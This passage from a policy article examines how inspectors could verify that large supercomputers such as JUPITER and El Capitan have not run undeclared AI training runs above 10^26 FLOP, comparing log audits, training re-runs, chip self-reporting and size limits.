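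Baker and colleagues list several ways around the problem. The operator could move simulations to ordinary processors, or replace them with neural networks that inspectors could check as AI. Either would be a large sacrifice for a scientific computing centre that bought its GPUs partly for simulation. Inspectors could also develop a separate test for each kind of simulation, or look at the code if it isn't sensitive. Sharing the code would be easy for most weather models but unacceptable for a nuclear weapons model.

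Network readings could add detail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world and take a fingerprint of the traffic, a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. Other parts of the system would have to handle the later analysis and the physical security of the site.

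During training, though, most of the traffic is between the chips. Devices on those internal links could capture the numbers the chips use in the computation. Cankaya prefers the outside links because the internal ones carry far more data, cost more to monitor and are sensitive to delays.

### Re-running samples of the work

If the operator declares a training run, inspectors can repeat small parts of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the data and settings for the steps in between. Inspectors pick two neighbouring copies, repeat the training from the first and compare their result with the second. The match is only approximate because small rounding differences build up.

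The cluster for these checks could be fairly small. Repeating a thousandth of a 10^26 FLOP run would take 256 H100s about two weeks at 16-bit precision and 34% utilisation.

Keeping the model and its data secret during a check is harder. Shavit proposes using a cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection, so that inspectors learn only the result. Cankaya doubts that rival states could agree on such a machine. According to the draft, nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya would have each side bring its own computer into a sealed room at the site. Both computers would receive the same data, and a result would leave the room only if their outputs matched.

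Researchers are still improving the method. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes how to re-run blocks of training inside secure hardware, checking many at once. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, the adjustments made to a model during training, so that checks need less computation. It also reviews cryptographic proofs that a computation took place, but finds that they are still too difficult and need too much computation for routine training of large models.

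These techniques test whether a declared run is genuine. If a laboratory says it trained no large model, inspectors have no run to repeat and must confirm what the machine did instead.

### Chips that report their own use

A chip could count its own operations, and the H100 already has counters that do this. But its designers built them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined state. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chip makers started now, secure counters would be widespread between 2032 and late 2034, when El Capitan may be close to retirement.

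In Shavit's design, a chip would instead save the part of the model in its memory at random moments and give inspectors only a fingerprint of it. The developer would later have to produce a training record that accounted for the fingerprint. Inspectors would also examine a few chips in person for tampering. They could do this at a neutral site, after the operator had removed sensitive parts such as storage.

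The first tests of complete systems are small. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot in which the engineering firm combines network devices and re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing is working inside a government-funded research institute, which makes its test more relevant to public machines. In the test, 16 H100s will run live work while the system compares a list of declared jobs with readings from the hardware. The institute will choose how to attack the system, and both have agreed to publish failures.

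Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* is a plan and reports no results yet. The company says the testbed is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that scaling it to 100,000 chips is an unsolved problem. JUPITER has nearly 1,500 times as many chips as the testbed.

### JUPITER: a check that could mostly use existing records

The figures below assume a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. They use each chip's full 8-bit speed, which no real training run would reach, so they cautiously overstate how quickly a machine could reach the threshold.

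| | JUPITER | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 23,536 | 45,000 |
| Chip-hours available in a year | 206 million | 394 million |
| Fewest chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP | 14 million | 14 million |
| Share of the year's chip-hours that inspectors must explain | 93% | 96% |
| Chips to examine each year if they logged their work | about 70 | about 130 |

EuroHPC JU, which owns JUPITER, would declare the number of chips in the machine, and inspectors would compare it with Nvidia's delivery records. The Jülich Supercomputing Centre would then provide the scheduler's logs, with jobs grouped by project. Inspectors could check the logs against the published list of projects and use power readings to confirm that chips reported as idle were not in use.

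Inspectors could skip projects that used less than 14 million chip-hours, unless several of them had trained the same model. For a large climate project, they could look at the code and repeat part of the simulation. For a large AI project, they could re-run samples of the training. The EU and Germany could keep some defence work secret, as long as all such projects together used less than 14 million chip-hours a year, or about 7% of the machine's capacity.

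Power readings could not replace the logs. Lucid hopes to estimate how much computing an H100 does from its power use, to within 10%. On JUPITER, a 10% error over a year would be about 21 million chip-hours, more than enough to hide a 10^26 FLOP run at full speed.

If the chips logged their own work, inspectors would need far less information about other jobs. In Shavit's example, each chip saves a trace about once every ten days. Only traces from the second half of a run would count as evidence of a 10^26 FLOP run. Spread over a year, that half would need at least 800 of JUPITER's chips, or 3.4%, and about 95% of the chips in use would have saved a trace in the past month. For a 90% chance of finding at least one such trace:

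chips to examine each year = log(1 − 0.90) ÷ log(1 − 0.034 × 0.95) ≈ 70

Shavit expects one inspector to manage at least 1,000 chips a year, so staffing would not be the obstacle. JUPITER would first need suitable logging software, and inspectors would still need a way to tell training from simulation.

Even without self-reporting chips, a check on JUPITER could rely mostly on records the operator already has. The check would be more convincing if inspectors could speak privately to staff. Baker and colleagues suggest that many employees make short visits to an office the inspectors control, so that nobody can tell who reported a problem. The security risk would be modest, since many of JUPITER's scientists already publish their work.

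### El Capitan: a check that could expose weapons work

Inspectors could probably confirm El Capitan's chip count while under escort and with sensitive equipment covered, much as inspectors counted warheads under New START. From the count, they could conclude only that the machine was fast enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

To rule out such a run, the inspectors would have to account for 96% of the machine's chip-hours, most of which go to weapons simulations. Cankaya's sealed room would keep the data at Livermore, but the inspectors' computer would have to read it to check it. If China were the inspecting country, the United States would be feeding nuclear weapons code into a Chinese computer. The safeguards might prevent a leak, but it is hard to imagine an American government taking the risk.

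Private interviews would raise a similar problem, since Livermore's staff know both weapons secrets and how their colleagues use the computer. Any alarm would also be hard to resolve, because a mismatch might come from a software fault or a random hardware error, as Cankaya notes. Baker and colleagues would respond to unclear evidence with questions, then closer investigation and more intrusive checks. Each step would require more access than Livermore had already been reluctant to give.

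Counting only low-precision operations might avoid some of this, because traditional weapons simulations rely heavily on 64-bit arithmetic. At the speed El Capitan reached on Linpack, 10^26 FLOP of 64-bit arithmetic would take about 640 days. A secure counter could therefore report a single total for low-precision work and reveal little about the simulations. But the counter would need hardware that El Capitan does not have, and the total would be harder to interpret if weapons scientists used more AI or mixed-precision methods.

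### Checking only part of a state's computers

The simplest compromise is to open only civilian machines to checks. Of the six public machines counted earlier, this would exempt only El Capitan, which has more than a third of their combined 8-bit speed and could finish a 10^26 FLOP run soonest at that precision. Checks on Frontier and JUPITER would build experience and trust, but they would give rivals little assurance about a secret military project.

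An agreement could instead limit the size of exempt machines. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can check a limit on ownership without knowing what the chips do. They only have to confirm the number of chips and look for hidden ones. A limit of about 9,400 H100e would keep a 10^26 FLOP run from finishing within six months, assuming 8-bit precision and 34% utilisation. The limit would have to apply to the combined size of all of a country's exempt machines.

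This would protect secrets well, but El Capitan is nearly five times the size allowed. The United States would have to shrink it, open most of it to inspection or persuade others to accept a much weaker limit. New chips would make the choice harder, since a little over 1,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips would reach the same limit. Baker and colleagues also mention a proposal to lock chips into small groups that are impractical for training. That might suit a machine that runs finished AI models, but large weapons simulations need fast connections across much of the machine.

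Another option is to reveal only whether any run exceeded the threshold. Cankaya thinks total training compute is too little information to enforce broader rules, such as bans on certain uses of AI. But a licence based on size depends on that figure. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also uses compute thresholds, because AI safety research is not yet developed enough to support more precise rules.

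A check that reports only yes or no would work well for JUPITER, where it would protect companies' models and data. It would help less at El Capitan, because it limits what inspectors learn but not what their equipment must examine. For military machines, a limit on total size is easier to check with existing methods. Shavit suggests that states could start by opening some of their chips to inspection and face pressure to add more over time. A government could begin with its civilian machines and agree to keep the total size of its exempt machines below a fixed limit, but that limit would have to be far below El Capitan's present size to prevent a 10^26 FLOP training run within six months.
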